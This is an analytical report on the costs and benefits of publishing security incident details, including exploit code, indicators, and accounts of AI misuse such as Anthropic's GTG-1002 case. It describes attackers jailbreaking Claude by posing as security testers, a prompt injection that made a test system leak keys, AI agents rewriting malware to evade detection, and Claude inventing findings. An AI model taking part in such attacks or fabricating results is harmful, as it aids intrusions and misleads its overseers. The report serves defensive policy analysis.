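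| Low-skill copyist | Time and an internet connection | Very little, unless the report includes a working artifact |
| Lone individual with some skill | Ability in one field, no colleagues | Missing steps from other fields |
| Insider | Access to the systems | How the company caught an earlier thief |

Organized criminals don't always wait for publication. Bettini (2026), in *VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report Separates Real-World Exploitation Activity from Theoretical Vulnerability Risk*, reports that 56.4 percent of the 2025 vulnerabilities linked to ransomware were first identified because someone was already exploiting them as zero-days. About a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. The ransomware gangs weren't necessarily the first to exploit these flaws. They may have bought the exploits or picked up flaws that spies had finished using, but many had a source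 other than published exploit code.

Lone attackers used to lack labor as well as knowledge. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who used stolen access keys for AI services and kept up a campaign against several victims. Anthropic thinks such a campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If AI now supplies the labor, a published method may be more useful to a lone attacker than it used to be.

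Insiders are hard to rank by skill. An employee who can already open the files containing a model's weights learns little from an account of how an outsider broke in. But if the report explains which alarm caught the outsider, the employee knows what to avoid. A developer can usually leave that detail out without making the report much less useful to other companies.

### Evidence that attackers read

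Attacks often follow published exploit code quickly. The security company Trustwave collected six months of data from honeypots it set up in six countries to imitate five common business products. According to Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC*, attackers began exploiting one flaw within six days of the release of a proof of concept and another within 17 days. Attacks made up 19 percent of the web traffic to the honeypots, and nearly all came from three botnets, networks of hijacked devices each controlled by one operator. Mozi sent 73 percent of the attacks, Kinsing 14 percent and Mirai 9 percent.

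A few readers of a published exploit can account for most of the attacks that use it. An operator who adds the exploit to a botnet can run it from thousands of machines whose owners have never heard of the flaw. When attacks begin after publication, the timing doesn't prove that the operators copied the published code. Trustwave's Ziv Mador advises companies to assume that attackers can reverse-engineer any patch, even without a proof of concept.

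There is also direct evidence that attackers read what security researchers write. *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, by Flores, Huq and colleagues, cites leaked messages in which members of the ransomware gang Conti discuss security companies' public posts several times. Anthropic describes an extortionist who appeared to collect reports submitted to HackerOne, a service through which companies pay outsiders for finding flaws, while preparing attacks on particular targets.

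The most detailed record concerns North Korean operators who pose as recruiters and trick job seekers, mostly in the cryptocurrency industry, into installing malware. On March 11, 2025, Validin, which provides data about internet infrastructure, published a post about Lazarus, the wider group that researchers associate with this campaign. Milenkoski, Madabushi and Kinion report in *Contagious Interview* that the operators began registering for Validin's free service within about 24 hours and opened nine accounts in roughly 15 minutes. Validin blocked them, but later left one account open on purpose so that it and the security company SentinelOne could watch the operators.

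The operators searched for 57 different items, including domain names and website titles. Most of these had appeared only in a public list of Lazarus indicators, in some cases less than an hour before. They didn't look up any of the indicators in Validin's own post, from which they seem to have learned only that the service existed. Several accounts searched for the same domain within two minutes, after one operator apparently shared the link with colleagues on Slack.

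These attackers read published indicators to find out what defenders knew about them, but they changed surprisingly little in response. After searching for "SkillMaster", a title used on several of their fake recruitment sites, they changed it to "SkillUp" on one site and left it on others. Registrars shut down many of the domains soon after the operators had looked them up. Milenkoski and colleagues suggest that replacing lost sites was easier than redesigning all of them. North Korea also sets annual revenue quotas for its cyber teams, which may encourage operators to protect their own sites instead of cooperating. The published indicators therefore remained useful to defenders even though the attackers had read them.

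The operators used Validin to check domain names before buying them, probably to avoid any that somebody had already reported as malicious. This gave them a small benefit.

A better-organized group can respond much faster. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware, then rewrote and rebuilt the malware until they stopped detecting it. Because the group could learn from the products themselves when its malware was detected, withholding indicators from a public report would do little to slow it down. Publishing them would help defenders only until the next rebuild.

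### The al-Qaeda memo

Attackers can also learn from publicity that a method is worth trying. The usual evidence is a message of April 15, 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri to Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief, which a journalist found on a computer bought in Kabul. Al-Zawahiri had been reading about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that despite their extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our ..." by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them from easily available materials.

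The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* suggests that he may have had the American defense secretary, William Cohen, in mind. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

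The memo is good evidence that at least one al-Qaeda leader thought Western warnings had drawn his attention to these weapons, but weaker evidence that the group would otherwise have ignored them. George Tenet, the former CIA director, traced the group's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway. Al-Qaeda's formal structure already included a committee on weapons of mass destruction by the early 1990s, and Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998. The warnings may have influenced which weapon the group chose more than whether it wanted one.

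The memo also doesn't show that publicity gave al-Qaeda a working method. Al-Zawahiri had a list of scientific articles and books to find, but he thought looking for a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way. The program began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The first specialist, a Pakistani microbiologist, couldn't obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. A successor worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. The warnings may have made al-Qaeda aware of the idea, but in the formula, a stayed very low.

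The exaggerated warnings may have wasted some of al-Qaeda's time. Al-Zawahiri had picked up the claim that these weapons were simple to make, and his organization then failed to make them. But a group with better scientists might have succeeded, so this is a weak defense of exaggeration.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) treats the al-Qaeda case as an example of openness backfiring. It compares the case with that of Japan, which took the international ban on biological weapons as a sign that Western powers found them useful, then developed and used its own. But the paper also warns that secrecy can leave well-meaning people unable to respond to a threat or more likely to cause an accident.

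AI developers face the same problem when they announce that a model made some kind of attack easy. Would-be attackers can learn from the announcement where to put their effort, even though it contains no artifact and might count as a harmless general warning. The risk is greatest when the method needs only a computer, because attackers aren't delayed by having to obtain something like the anthrax strain.

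### Copycats of AI misuse

A public account of an AI misuse campaign could give other criminals a plan to follow. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude, Anthropic's model, in attacks that Anthropic detected in September 2025. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same way of operating in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

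The later cases date from December 2025 to August 2026, so their timing is consistent with copying. It is also consistent with many people having the same idea, since dividing an attack into small tasks and handing them to AI agents is an obvious thing to try once the agents are good enough. Anthropic notes that publicly available tools such as PentAGI reproduce much of the same structure. An attacker could have downloaded one of those without reading about the Chinese group.

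To show that an attacker copied an earlier campaign from a public report, an investigator would need to find details in both attacks that two people would be unlikely to invent separately, such as the same odd division of tasks or nearly the same instructions to the model. Those details would have to appear in the report and not in some earlier tool. If the attacker was already working this way before November 2025, the report can't have been the source. There appears to be no well-documented case yet of attackers copying an AI misuse campaign from a public report. A developer might find one in its own logs, for example if an attacker pasted parts of the report into a conversation with the model.

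Even shared details can mislead, because some attackers copy to put the blame on somebody else. Flores and colleagues mention North Korean groups that added Russian-language material to their malware, and expect AI to make such forgery easier. heise online's *Vibe malware* suggests that copying from security reports will appeal more to such groups than to newcomers. If so, detailed reports may help even very capable attackers disguise themselves as someone else.

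### When an AI model reads the report

Shevlane and Dafoe's zone has a lower edge because some readers can't turn a description into working steps, but an AI model may be able to do that for them. Patrick Fussell, the company's head of adversary simulation, makes this argument in an IBM opinion article, *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*. Six years ago, an inexperienced attacker who read about a new technique still had to set up a lab, troubleshoot failed attempts and practice, which gave defenders time they could use. Published research now trains models that can do much of this work, so Fussell expects researchers to share their newest techniques in private groups instead. He accepts that beginners will then find it harder to learn, and that companies that relied on public research to detect attacks will have to invest in private partnerships.

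Fussell gives no measurements, and training data may be the less important part of the problem. An attacker can paste yesterday's incident report into a model trained a year ago, and keeping reports out of training data would not prevent that.

Flores and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro gave an AI coding tool their company's published analysis of an espionage group called Earth Alux and asked it to recreate the group's malware. The tool, using Claude Opus 4, wrote the code first in Python and then in C. The result resembled the original to the extent that the analysis had described it, and more detailed reports led to more accurate code. The researchers also found it easy to get around safety restrictions by using uncensored models that anyone can download.

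For most reports, though, somebody with technical skill still had to turn the code into a working tool. Flores and colleagues write that nonprogrammers can now get "somewhat functional code", which is well short of a successful attack. Professionals ran their test, so it can't show how far a novice would get. A controlled test would give novices the same model, with and without the report, and measure how many produced something that worked. Newer models would probably do better than the one they used. They conclude that the benefits of publishing outweigh the risks, but their experiment measured only the risks, and Trend Micro has a commercial interest in publishing such analyses. More practically, they suggest that publishers test how someone could misuse a draft with a model before publishing it.

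Much of the exploit code that people publish with AI's help doesn't work. VulnCheck (2026) found that many AI-written proofs of concept from 2025 were "non-functional or outright fake". *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's reviewers have accepted about 45 percent of the exploits they examined on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2026, down from about 51 percent previously. Most of the rejected entries contained no exploit, and many of those were AI-written summaries. The next most common rejects were AI-written code that only looked like an exploit. One was presented as an exploit for a flaw in libssh2, a library for encrypted connections, but never used the encryption needed to reach the flaw.

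This is weaker evidence against Fussell than it looks. Peterson thinks people often post fake exploits to attract attention or improve a résumé, so they have little reason to test them. A criminal who gets working code from a model has a strong reason to test it, but no reason to post it on GitHub. The number of real exploits may also be growing even as their share falls. VulnCheck reviewed exploits and write-ups from all sources about 40 percent faster in 2026 than in 2025. If GitHub entries grew by the same percentage, the reviewers would be accepting over 20 percent more entries each month, even though they accept a smaller share.

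Fake exploits waste the time of attackers who copy code without being able to tell whether it is real, and a few infect whoever runs them. Peterson describes someone who took one of VulnCheck's scanning programs, added a hidden command that downloaded malware, and reposted it. Defenders run the same risk, and some commercial security products count exploits posted on GitHub as signs of danger without checking that they work.

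If many more people could now exploit published flaws, attack data should eventually show it. Like VulnCheck's data on early attacks, Rapid7's counts for the second quarter of 2026 show little sign of this. New high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities had doubled in a year, while the number of newly exploited ones stayed at around 40. But these counts include each flaw only once, however many groups exploit it, so they could miss many new attackers using the same few flaws.

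AI can also change the upper edge of the zone. In the earlier example, the novice gained 2 points from publication. If a model raised a from 0.02 to 0.3, the gain would be about 30 points. If the model also helped the novice find flaws without a report, raising p to 0.5, the gain would fall to 15. Both changes would make the novice more dangerous, but publication would be responsible for less of the danger in the second case. Withholding details is therefore most useful while models are much better at using a description of a flaw than at finding the flaw themselves.

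The same models help defenders read reports. A company with one security employee could ask a model to turn an incident report into a search of the company's old records, or into a harmless test like the one Rescorla built by hand for OpenSSL. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, has also made the account of the Chinese espionage campaign easier for defenders to use. Its entry on the campaign lists what the attackers did at each stage, from reconnaissance to data theft, so a security team can compare the list with its own defenses.

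When attackers and defenders both use a model to act on a published report, defenders have more work left after the model finishes. An attacker can try the model's code on many targets and needs it to work only once, while a defender has to check that a new detection rule doesn't flag legitimate traffic. Defenders also have to test and install patches, which is slow no matter how quickly they read the report.

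## Working artifacts and written accounts

Leaving code out of an incident report makes sense only if a working tool is more dangerous than an explanation people have to work from. Two leaks from before AI models could write exploits suggest that working tools usually were more dangerous. In both cases the weakness was already public when the tool came out, so the leaks give some idea of what the tool added.

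### EternalBlue

EternalBlue is an exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. Most analysts believe the US National Security Agency developed it. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on March 14, 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on April 14. On May 12, 59 days after the patch but only 28 days after the exploit was published, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded payment. On June 27, other attackers used it in NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but destroyed data.

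Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least a third of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. Health officials estimated that the trusts cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military for NotPetya and said the attack caused billions of dollars in damage.

Skilled readers could have worked out the flaw from Microsoft's patch in March, but no worm on WannaCry's scale appeared until the EternalBlue tool was public. Symantec's analysts found that attackers had used an almost identical earlier version of WannaCry between February and April, spreading it with stolen passwords, and that it reached only a few organizations. After they added EternalBlue, it infected hundreds of thousands of computers within days.

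NotPetya is weaker evidence because it would have done some of its damage without EternalBlue. It entered companies through a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software and could also spread with stolen passwords.

### Mirai

Mirai is malware that took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers by trying factory passwords, then used the devices to flood websites with traffic. Its author posted the source code on a hackers' forum on September 30, 2016. According to Softpedia's *Mirai botnet continues to grow after source code leak* (2016), he hoped that copycats would make his own botnet harder to find. Investigators identified him by the following January.

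*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, tracked the malware from August 2016 to February 2017 and found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another. The original group attacked the security journalist Brian Krebs's website before the release of Mirai's source code. Twenty-one days after the release, a different group attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites. That attack disrupted Amazon, Netflix and Twitter, though the attackers were probably aiming at gaming services. Another group spent weeks attacking a telephone company in Liberia.

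Running a large botnet took little originality. By one measure, the group that attacked Dyn controlled the largest of the 33 botnets, yet its malware samples showed no sign of development. A group that kept adding new passwords ranked only 19th.

Attackers had known about factory passwords for years. An earlier botnet, Carna, had used them to take over about 420,000 devices. Attackers therefore learned little about the weakness from the released code, but it spared them the work of writing a program to exploit it. The attack on Krebs's website, nine days before the release, had also shown how powerful such a botnet could be, and that publicity may have prompted some of the copying.

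The release increased the number of infected devices less than the number of botnets suggests. Mirai already controlled 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September. The total peaked at about 600,000 in late November, when somebody added an exploit for home routers that the original malware didn't use. By the end of February it had fallen to about 100,000. The botnets were competing for many of the same devices, and the malware shut down any rival infections it found. Softpedia reported in October that copycats had more than doubled the size of the botnet, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The difference could come from counting internet addresses, because a device can change its address many times. Antonakakis and colleagues also can't say how many people were behind the 33 groups, and the original author could have run several of them.

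Defenders used the code too. The researchers used text in the released source to write a detection signature that distinguished Mirai from other malware caught by their decoys. The password list helped them identify which manufacturers' products were at risk. But engineers at the internet company Akamai had already worked out how infected devices communicated with their control servers, using samples captured before the release.

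Nobody can withdraw tools or leaked model weights once people have copied them. In July 2018 somebody posted the code for seven new Mirai variants, and Avast's *Hacker creates seven new variants of the Mirai botnet* found that they differed little from the original. Criminals also use tools published for legitimate testing. Moses, of Amazon, reports that in October and November 2026 the company's decoys captured requests from AI agents that criminals were running on ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing network security.

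### React2Shell

EternalBlue and Mirai were finished weapons, which a responsible researcher would be unlikely to publish. But researchers regularly publish proofs of concept, and in December 2025 several appeared within days for a flaw nicknamed React2Shell. The flaw was in React Server Components, software that many websites use to build their pages. It let an attacker without a password run code on a vulnerable server by sending one specially written web request. According to Security Affairs' *AWS*, React's developers learned of the flaw on November 29, then announced it and released a patch on December 3.

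Datadog's *CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell)* (2025) compares what researchers published with the requests that the monitoring company saw.

| Date (UTC) | What became public | What Datadog saw |
|---|---|---|
| From December 3 | The patch and, a few hours later, a proof of concept that didn't work | Scanning from about 10 p.m., with attempts that used the broken code |
| December 4 | Working code from Moritz Sanft, a security engineer | A switch to Sanft's code, with continuous activity from about 11 p.m. |
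| December 5, morning | Code from Lachlan Davidson, who had discovered the flaw | Another switch, to Davidson's code |

The requests contained the published code, which is more direct evidence of copying than a rise in attacks after publication. Some came from security companies checking for the flaw. The people who sent the broken code apparently hadn't tested it, so reports of "exploitation attempts" in the first hours don't establish that anyone got in.

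Attackers were getting in by December 5. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) describes a server on which somebody installed a cryptocurrency miner that morning. Over the next two days, other attackers added backdoors and remote-control tools. More than 100 IP addresses sent the server suspicious requests. The owner found out only after a user reported that somebody had replaced the website with a warning, in four languages, to install the patch.

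Davidson could not have kept a working exploit out of circulation for long. Sanft published one first, and *React2Shell Reflections* (Jones, 2026) dates the first usable public exploit to within 30 hours of the patch. So at least one person other than the discoverer could build one in about a day. Moses reports attempts by Chinese state-linked groups within hours of the announcement. If any of those attempts succeeded before Sanft's code came out, the attackers had written their own exploit.

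Publication helped some defenders. Datadog initially described the conditions for an attack as unclear, but Sanft's code showed owners that even a blank website with default settings was vulnerable. Large defenders needed the code less. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports that rules for blocking the attack were detecting heavy activity within hours of the announcement, before any working exploit was public. The company gave the rules to all its customers, including non-paying ones. The rules recorded 582 million hits by December 11, but several of the most common tools behind them identified themselves as belonging to security companies, so the total doesn't show how many attacks there were.

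### Should researchers publish exploit code?

In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 argues that capable attackers will write their own exploit if a flaw is worth using, and that defenders without the code can't test whether their detection works. AI models can now turn a published exploit into detection rules within seconds. McKee accepts that publication also lets unskilled people run code they don't understand, which makes attacks more likely.

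McKee opens with React2Shell, where by his account attackers used a public proof of concept against more than 50 organizations within hours. The example supports his claim that some attackers don't wait for published code, but it is awkward for his side because it also shows how quickly others use that code once it is public. Writing a detection rule in seconds helps only if companies install it before those attackers reach them, and a company that can install a rule that fast could perhaps have installed the patch.

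Waiting to publish exploit details gives owners time to patch, but it doesn't prevent a rush of attacks. In 2018 a researcher published exploit details for two flaws in Drupal, a program for running websites, after its developers had released patches. Attempts to exploit the flaws surged in April and May, then quickly faded. SecurityWeek's *Blunt the Effect of the Two-Edged Sword of Vulnerability Disclosures*, written by a security vendor's marketing chief, attributes the decline mainly to fast patching. For React2Shell, working exploit code appeared about a day after the patch, which is too soon for most companies to have installed it.

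Another option is to publish an attack tool only with a defense against it. Elastic's *Why we release our security research* describes how Endgame, a company that Elastic later bought, released a program for disguising malware from AI-based detectors along with the best defense it knew. Endgame judged that the program would add little to what attackers could do, because they had much easier ways to avoid detection. It also recommended that people with no stake in a release debate it first. The article acknowledges that this approach works less well for AI that imitates people, because a software update can't make human readers better at detecting it.

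Withholding details may also fail. Moses reports that on October 17, 2026, an Amazon decoy recorded an attempt to exploit a flaw called PHP2Shell, whose details were under embargo until disclosure four days later. Someone may have leaked the details or found the flaw independently. But this was a single attempt, and it could have been a researcher's test.

### An account without indicators

Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002, its name for a Chinese espionage group that used Claude, contained no exploit code. Anthropic wrote that the group had targeted about 30 organizations and that investigators had confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators persuaded Claude to take part by claiming that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defenses. They gave it small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude used mostly open-source tools.

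The report describes the campaign phase by phase. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

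Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 left out the attackers' addresses and domain names, file hashes, CVE identifiers, the wording of the prompts and the names of the victims. Security researchers complained that it lacked indicators of compromise, which security companies routinely publish. JPCERT/CC's article about one server lists eleven file hashes and two server addresses, but a company that feared GTG-1002 had attacked it had nothing comparable to search for. Outsiders also couldn't check the attribution to China or the 80 to 90 percent estimate, because the evidence was in conversations that only Anthropic and the attackers had seen.

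Anthropic said it was publishing the case to help industry, governments and researchers strengthen their defenses. It had notified the authorities, industry partners and affected organizations, so some defenders may have received the missing details privately. Anthropic didn't explain in the report why it left them out. Hashes might not have helped much, since the attackers relied on tools that legitimate testers also use. Addresses could have been more useful, especially to a victim that Anthropic hadn't identified.

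The research company Forrester defends such reports in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*. It argues that only the companies running AI models can see this kind of misuse, and that security teams who dismiss the reports as hype will miss the warning. It also objects to judging AI developers by the standards of the best security vendors. Forrester admits that the reports are marketing, meant to show customers that the developer caught and stopped the attackers.

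Forrester recommends using the reports to brief company boards, plan tests and justify budgets. These are real uses, but none of them would help a security analyst determine whether GTG-1002 was in the company's network. The researchers who complained mostly wanted help with that, so Forrester's defense doesn't fully answer them.

Other AI developers could use the report to look for customers who claim to be security testers, send several requests a second for long periods, and feed in far more data than they get back as text. Anthropic used the last two signs to conclude that Claude was working largely on its own. Attackers could use the same details to avoid detection by slowing their requests or spreading the work over more accounts.

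### Knowing that a method works

By showing that this way of working had succeeded against real organizations, the report could also save would-be attackers a lot of effort.

As an invented example, suppose an attacker has thought of 20 ways to misuse a model, each of which takes a week to try. The attacker believes there is a 20 percent chance that exactly one works and an 80 percent chance that none does. If one works, finding it takes 10.5 weeks on average. If none works, the attacker wastes all 20 weeks. The expected length of the search is

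0.2 × 10.5 + 0.8 × 20 = 18.1 weeks

Suppose an attacker has 20 methods to try, each takes a week to test, and only one such search in five finds a method that works. Each success then takes about 90 weeks of work on average. If a report reveals that one of the 20 methods works, without identifying it, the average falls to 10.5 weeks. Naming the method reduces it to one week, so most of the time saved comes from learning that the search will succeed.

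The example assumes that the method still works on at least one company's model when the report comes out.

A case in Anthropic's September 2026 report shows how easily attackers can reuse a method that has worked. A Russian-speaking criminal hid instructions in material that an AI company's automated test system processed, and the system disclosed its access keys. The criminal then tried similar techniques, adjusted slightly for each target, on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

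The same report mentions that a hacktivist created administrator accounts on at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. Anthropic briefly describes the general type of flaw. That description isn't an exploit, but a skilled reader would know from it which part of the program to examine and that the search was worthwhile, unless WordPress's developers had already fixed the flaw.

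With AI models, a description of the method may be most of what an attacker needs. A software exploit fails if the code is slightly wrong, but GTG-1002's pretext was a claim to be doing security tests, and anyone can make that claim in their own words. Anthropic withheld the prompts, but a reader could write a similar one from a single sentence of the report. Getting Claude to keep working through a long attack would still take skill.

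### Indicators between the two

Indicators help an attacker less than a tool does, and they give a defender something to search for. Their main drawback is that attackers learn what defenders have noticed. Cloudflare published the identifying names that two scanning programs sent in React2Shell requests, one of which was React2ShellScanner. An operator who read the list could change the name in seconds, though anyone who checked old records would still find the old name. North Korean operators read published indicators but changed few of the details that exposed them.

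Indicators can also contain material that attackers can use. Datadog published examples of malicious requests so that defenders could recognize them, but some of those requests contained complete exploits. A prompt injection presents the same problem, because the text that a defender needs to recognize is the attack itself. JPCERT/CC printed the exact settings an attacker had used to turn an open-source networking tool into a backdoor, which lets defenders search for those settings but also lets other attackers copy them.

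Published exploits can help attackers who are looking for different flaws. Anthropic describes Chinese-speaking operators whose AI agents consulted earlier proofs of concept to work out what flaws a new product might have. The agents then wrote exploit code and tested it on copies of the product in a lab.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by describing behavior that many attackers share. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the results to improve its detection of high-risk behavior. Such patterns are harder for attackers to change than an address, though they don't identify a particular intruder.

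Anthropic's September 2026 report does contain indicators, including addresses that attackers used and identifiers for their Telegram groups. According to the radio station WDBO, it also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts. These additions may be a response to the earlier criticism. Because one report can contain several of the levels below, anyone deciding what to leave out has to consider each item separately.

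| Level of detail | Use to attackers | Use to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | GTG-1002: a pretext that worked, and a warning that Claude invents results | GTG-1002: other developers can look for similar accounts, but companies have no traces to search for |
| Patch and announcement | React2Shell: an outsider had a working exploit within about 30 hours | React2Shell: owners could fix their servers the same day |
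| Indicators | Cloudflare's list: operators learned which scanner names to change | JPCERT/CC's hashes and addresses: companies could check for the same intruders |
| Proof of concept | React2Shell: senders copied each new version as it came out | React2Shell: Datadog confirmed that default websites were vulnerable |
| Finished tool | EternalBlue: WannaCry spread worldwide 28 days after the leak | Mirai: researchers used the source code to recognize later samples |

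## Thefts and leaks at AI developers

A theft from an AI developer can do harm when someone uses the stolen material, or when someone else learns from a published account how to carry out a similar theft. People who discuss leaks often fail to distinguish between these harms. In most known cases, nearly all the visible harm came from the stolen material, but a report can do serious harm if it describes a method of entry that still works.

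### Leaked weights and an open database

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them where anyone could download them. News stories about the leak may have sent a few more people to look, but they added little because anyone who wanted the weights could already find them (in the terms used earlier, counterfactual possession was high). That July, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, which further limited how much difference the leak could make.

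A model called "miqu" appeared online in January 2024. Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that it was an older model of its own and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The confirmation identified the model for people who had downloaded it, but gave no one access they didn't already have. It was also a useful warning to other developers about sharing weights with customers before release.

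If nobody has posted the stolen weights, potential buyers could learn from a report of the theft that a copy exists, but they would still have to find the thief and pay.

Publishing details of a security hole is much more dangerous before it is fixed. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held users' chat histories and secret keys. Wiz told DeepSeek and published its findings only after DeepSeek had closed the database. If Wiz had published the address first, any reader could have copied the records. Because the database was already closed, the article was of almost no use to a thief, but other developers could use it to check whether they had made the same mistake.

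### Google's trade secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described the chips, networking hardware and software that Google uses to train large AI models, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the documents to his own computer. The case became public in March 2024, when the department announced four charges in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

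Ding used his knowledge of Google's systems to attract investors. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a document from the company he founded in China mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". There appears to be no public evidence that he built such a system, so the harm to Google is hard to estimate.

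In January 2026, a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports a sentence of one day less than 12 months, longer than the standard range of zero to six months. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

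The prosecution made many details public without revealing the secrets themselves. The Justice Department named the types of technology Ding took, which doesn't help anyone build them. Other developers could learn to check for two things. The first is employees uploading files to personal accounts on a cloud service the company itself runs, since that traffic may look like ordinary work. The second is employees lending their identification cards to hide an absence. Prosecutors alleged that Ding had an intern use his card while he was in China to make it look as though he was at the office. A company can check for this by comparing its door records with employees' login locations.

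Dishonest employees can also read about these tricks, but neither is hard to think of. They would gain more from knowing how Google caught him, which the department's account of the verdict leaves out.

### Copying a model through its outputs

A competitor can imitate a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude in violation of Anthropic's terms of service.

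| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | What Anthropic used to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Technical traces, and timing that matched its published product plans |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Data attached to requests, which matched public profiles of senior staff |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Data attached to requests, which led to specific researchers |

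The three used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Whether this counts as theft is disputed, and Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The exchange counts don't measure how much the copied models improved. Anthropic argues that such models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, but it didn't measure the harm they did.

When Anthropic published its description of how Claude was copied, the copiers' means of access was still partly open. They used proxy services, which resell access to AI models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic bans an account, a new one replaces it. A developer that wanted to copy Claude could already buy access from such a service, so Anthropic's description of the method gave it little extra help.

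Anthropic's explanation of how it caught the copiers was more useful to them. It disclosed that DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and a careful operator could change both. The copiers could also adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic shared its technical indicators only with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities, which kept the more precise evidence from the copiers.

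Other developers could use the public report to look for the same pattern of tens of thousands of similar requests, spread over many accounts and focused on one narrow skill. In September 2026 three American agencies warned that six China-based companies had copied capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The number of companies doesn't show whether copying has spread since February or other developers have found more of it because they started looking.

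Anthropic also had a political reason to publish. It supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and argues in the same post that distillation makes those restrictions look less effective than they are. This motive doesn't make the accusations false, but outsiders can't check most of them, as with the report on GTG-1002.

### The key thefts of October 2026

In October 2026 attackers broke into a series of companies that host or build tools for AI software. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) counted nine companies that had disclosed incidents by the end of the month. The count later reached 14, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The attackers were mostly looking for access keys, which let a customer's software use an AI model and bill the customer. A thief can run models at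 the victim's expense or resell the access, a crime known as LLMjacking.

Read and McCarthy of Wiz tracked two of the stolen keys. Within 30 minutes of the theft, somebody made a single request with each key to see whether it worked. For the next few days, each key received only 14 to 120 requests a day, apparently to check that the owner hadn't cancelled it. Starting on the fourth day, the thieves used one key to make about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, about 90 percent of which succeeded. The second key, which had restrictions on its use, turned up a week after the theft in what looked like a reselling operation, and a single address made about 1.7 million requests with it in 13 hours. At list prices, the use of both keys came to more than $100,000.

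Prompt notice would have helped a great deal here. The first key's daily checks came to fewer than 500 requests over four days, so an owner who cancelled it within three days would have avoided well over 99 percent of the misuse. Wiz alerted Northflank, a hosting company, on October 30, and Northflank then told its customers to assume that thieves had all the passwords and keys stored in their settings, and to replace them.

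Thieves also learn from a notice that the stolen keys may soon stop working, so they might start using them at once. Some charges could then come sooner, but the thieves would have less time to run them up.

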